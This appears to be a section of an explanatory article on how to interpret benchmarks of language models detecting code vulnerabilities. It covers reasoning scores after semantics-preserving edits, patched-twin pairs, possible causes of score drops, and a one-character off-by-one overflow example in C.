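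### Right verdict, wrong reasoning

A model can also keep the right verdict while its reasoning fails. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) gave credit for detecting a flaw only if the model also identified its root cause. GPT-5 compared each explanation with a reference. Human reviewers checked 400 of these comparisons and found that 9% of GPT-5's rejections and 1.5% of its acceptances were wrong.

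Ten models reviewed 114 real vulnerabilities and their patched versions. The reasoning was wrong in 30.3% of their correct verdicts. In a separate example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labelled a function vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a harmless line and described the faulty line as "good practice", so a developer who trusted the explanation would have fixed the wrong line.

Lu and colleagues tested whether models still reason correctly after code is changed, using 100 small programs from Juliet, a public collection of code with planted flaws. They removed comments and names that gave away the answer, then applied 26 kinds of change from Rao and colleagues' CodeMorph without touching the lines that caused the flaw. Every altered program had to compile and pass a check by two reviewers.

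The table shows reasoning F1 for four of the models. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision (the share of a model's reports that are right) and R is recall.

| Model | Open question: original | Open question: altered | Flaw type given: original | Flaw type given: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 22.9 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
| Grok 4 | 69.2 | 23.6 | 92.8 | 72.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 89.1 | 72.1 | 88.7 | 65.2 |
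| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 | 24.1 | 51.5 | 57.8 |
| Average of all ten | 53.5 | 26.8 | 62.0 | 47.5 |

The average fell by 26.7 points when the prompt asked an open question and by 14.5 when it named the type of flaw to look for. The difference was larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost 46 points with the open question but only 16 when the prompt named the type.

Claude Sonnet 4's score rose when it knew the type. Lu and colleagues found that the model recognized the inserted changes, and suggest that its developers may have trained it to resist them. A simpler explanation is that the model became much more willing to report a flaw. The published precision and recall imply that it correctly explained 41 flaws instead of 26, but that its false alarms also rose from 25 to 49, out of roughly 50 safe programs.

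### What a fall can mean

The results don't establish Lu and colleagues' conclusion that any fall in score shows reliance on irrelevant features of the code. They reason that the flaw itself hadn't changed, but the altered programs may have been harder to follow, or the models may have memorized parts of Juliet. The paper also leaves unclear whether the original programs in the comparison still contained comments that gave away the answers. If they did, part of the fall came from removing those comments.

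Each explanation predicts a different result in some further comparison:

| Possible cause of a fall | Comparison to make | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variation | Original against itself, over repeated runs | Answers change as often without an edit |
| Broken label | Witness input run on every variant, and its location checked | The flaw has gone, or the label points to the wrong line |
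| Longer input | Same number of neutral lines in the same place | Neutral lines cause the same fall |
| Reliance on names | Sensible new names against meaningless ones | Only meaningless names cause a fall |
| Memorization | Same edits on code newer than the model's training data | The newer code shows a much smaller fall |
| Greater difficulty | Questions about what the variant does on harmless inputs | The model gets these wrong too |

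The label check comes first, because a broken label makes every other comparison meaningless.

To test for memorization, the tester compares how much the same edits lower a model's accuracy on well-known public code and on code written after its training ended. Suppose accuracy drops 18 points on the public code, from 80% to 62%, and 4 points on the new code, from 70% to 66%. The extra 14-point drop suggests memorization, provided the two sets are otherwise similar. If the new code is much simpler, for instance, the edits may do less harm there because of its simplicity. *RustMizan*'s deliberately trained models show an extreme case of memorization.

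Replacing names with equally sensible ones helps to separate the effects of memorization and difficulty. If `save_name` becomes `store_username`, the function is as easy to read as before, but its text no longer matches anything the model memorized. A drop in score after this change is therefore hard to attribute to difficulty. Rabbi and Yang's small repair models showed such a drop.

Relying on names can be reasonable, since a human reviewer would use them too. It is a mistake when a name contradicts the code and the model follows the name. Only tests with misleading names can detect this mistake.

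Several causes can also act together. An agent may find renamed code harder to search, spend longer searching and then run out of tokens. Raising the token budget would then recover some of the lost answers but would not explain why the search took longer.

### Stable but wrong

A score that doesn't fall is just as hard to interpret. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would have a worst-case score of 100% on the 200 vulnerable samples.

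A model that reviews both a vulnerable function and its patched version can get both right, call both vulnerable, call both safe, or get both wrong. A program that always answers "vulnerable" never gets a pair right, and random guessing gets a quarter of pairs right. According to *Trusting the Tool*, even large general-purpose models rarely judge both versions correctly on PrimeVul, the dataset that introduced this paired scoring.

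In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (January 2026), Huang, Sun and colleagues showed how much the choice of safe code matters. They trained five open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters on vulnerable C and C++ functions. One training set also contained patched versions of those functions, and the other contained unrelated safe functions.

Models trained on unrelated functions to give only a verdict had an F1 between 78 and 84 on new test samples of the same kind. When the safe functions in the test were patched versions instead, the models still found about 97% of the vulnerable functions but also flagged 94 to 95% of the patched ones. Their F1 was about 72 to 73. The published rates imply that about 57% of the test functions were vulnerable, so always answering "vulnerable" would also score about 73.

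Huang and colleagues also trained versions of the models on step-by-step explanations written by a stronger model. They then made seven simple changes to the test code, such as renaming functions and adding unreachable code. The F1 of the models trained only on verdicts fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points. The models trained on explanations mostly lost about one point or less, and the researchers describe them as much more robust.

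That stability is less impressive when we consider the models' ability to tell vulnerable code from patched code. The table shows results for models trained and tested on patched pairs.

| Model | Training | Vulnerable code flagged | Patched code flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Verdicts only | 72.4% | 62.5% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B | With explanations | 49.3% | 43.0% | 6.3 |
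| Llama 3.1 8B | Verdicts only | 77.7% | 67.6% | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With explanations | 59.8% | 54.0% | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Verdicts only | 56.7% | 45.8% | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | With explanations | 52.8% | 49.7% | 3.1 |

A model that can't tell the two kinds of code apart has a difference of zero. The more stable versions of these three models were closer to zero, so they had less ability to lose, and their stability is poor evidence that they understood the flaws better.

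A benchmark can combine both requirements by giving credit for a sample only if the model is right on every variant of the vulnerable code and every variant of its twin. A model that always gives the same answer then scores zero.

### Edits that should change the answer

Patched twins belong to a wider group of tests in which an edit should change the model's answer. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, October 2026) includes both edits that change a program's behaviour and edits that preserve it, and applies between one and five to each of 418 short Python programs. Five kinds of edit, such as renaming a variable or adding a branch that never runs, preserve behaviour, while four kinds, such as swapping plus and minus signs or reversing a comparison, change it.

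The models first had to say whether the original and edited programs behave the same, which they do in half of the 4,500 pairs. When exactly one edit had changed the behaviour, the models also had to pick that edit's type from a list.

| Model | Do they behave the same? | Which edit changed the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 99.7% | 93.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 94.7% | 54.4% |
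| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.9% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 55.5% | 61.1% |

Mistral-Small-24B almost matched the best models on the yes-or-no question but often couldn't identify the edit responsible. With five edits in a program, it named the right one only 35% of the time. It may often have detected a difference without identifying what it was.

GPT-4.1 nano nearly always answered "no", which its overall accuracy of 55.5% doesn't show. It was right on 99.3% of the pairs that behave differently but only 11.6% of those that behave the same. It would have scored almost perfectly on a benchmark that contained only behaviour-changing edits. The worked example in the prompt also had the answer "no", but removing it only raised accuracy on the pairs that behave the same to 31.2%.

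Saghatchian and colleagues ran each program's tests to label whether its behaviour had changed. The "changed" labels are more reliable than the "unchanged" ones, because a failed test proves that the behaviour changed, but a program can pass every test and still behave differently.

A security benchmark can't simply reuse such edits, because changing a program's behaviour may not affect its vulnerability. The edit has to affect the flaw itself. In the patched twin, changing one comparison is enough:

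```c
    if (strlen(name) > sizeof(buf))
        return;
```

The patched version uses `>=`, which rejects every name of 16 characters or more. With `>`, a 16-character name, which needs 17 bytes, passes the check and overflows the 16-byte buffer. The function is vulnerable again, although it still contains a length check and differs from the safe version by one character. A model that answers "safe" to both versions has probably noticed the check without working out what it allows.
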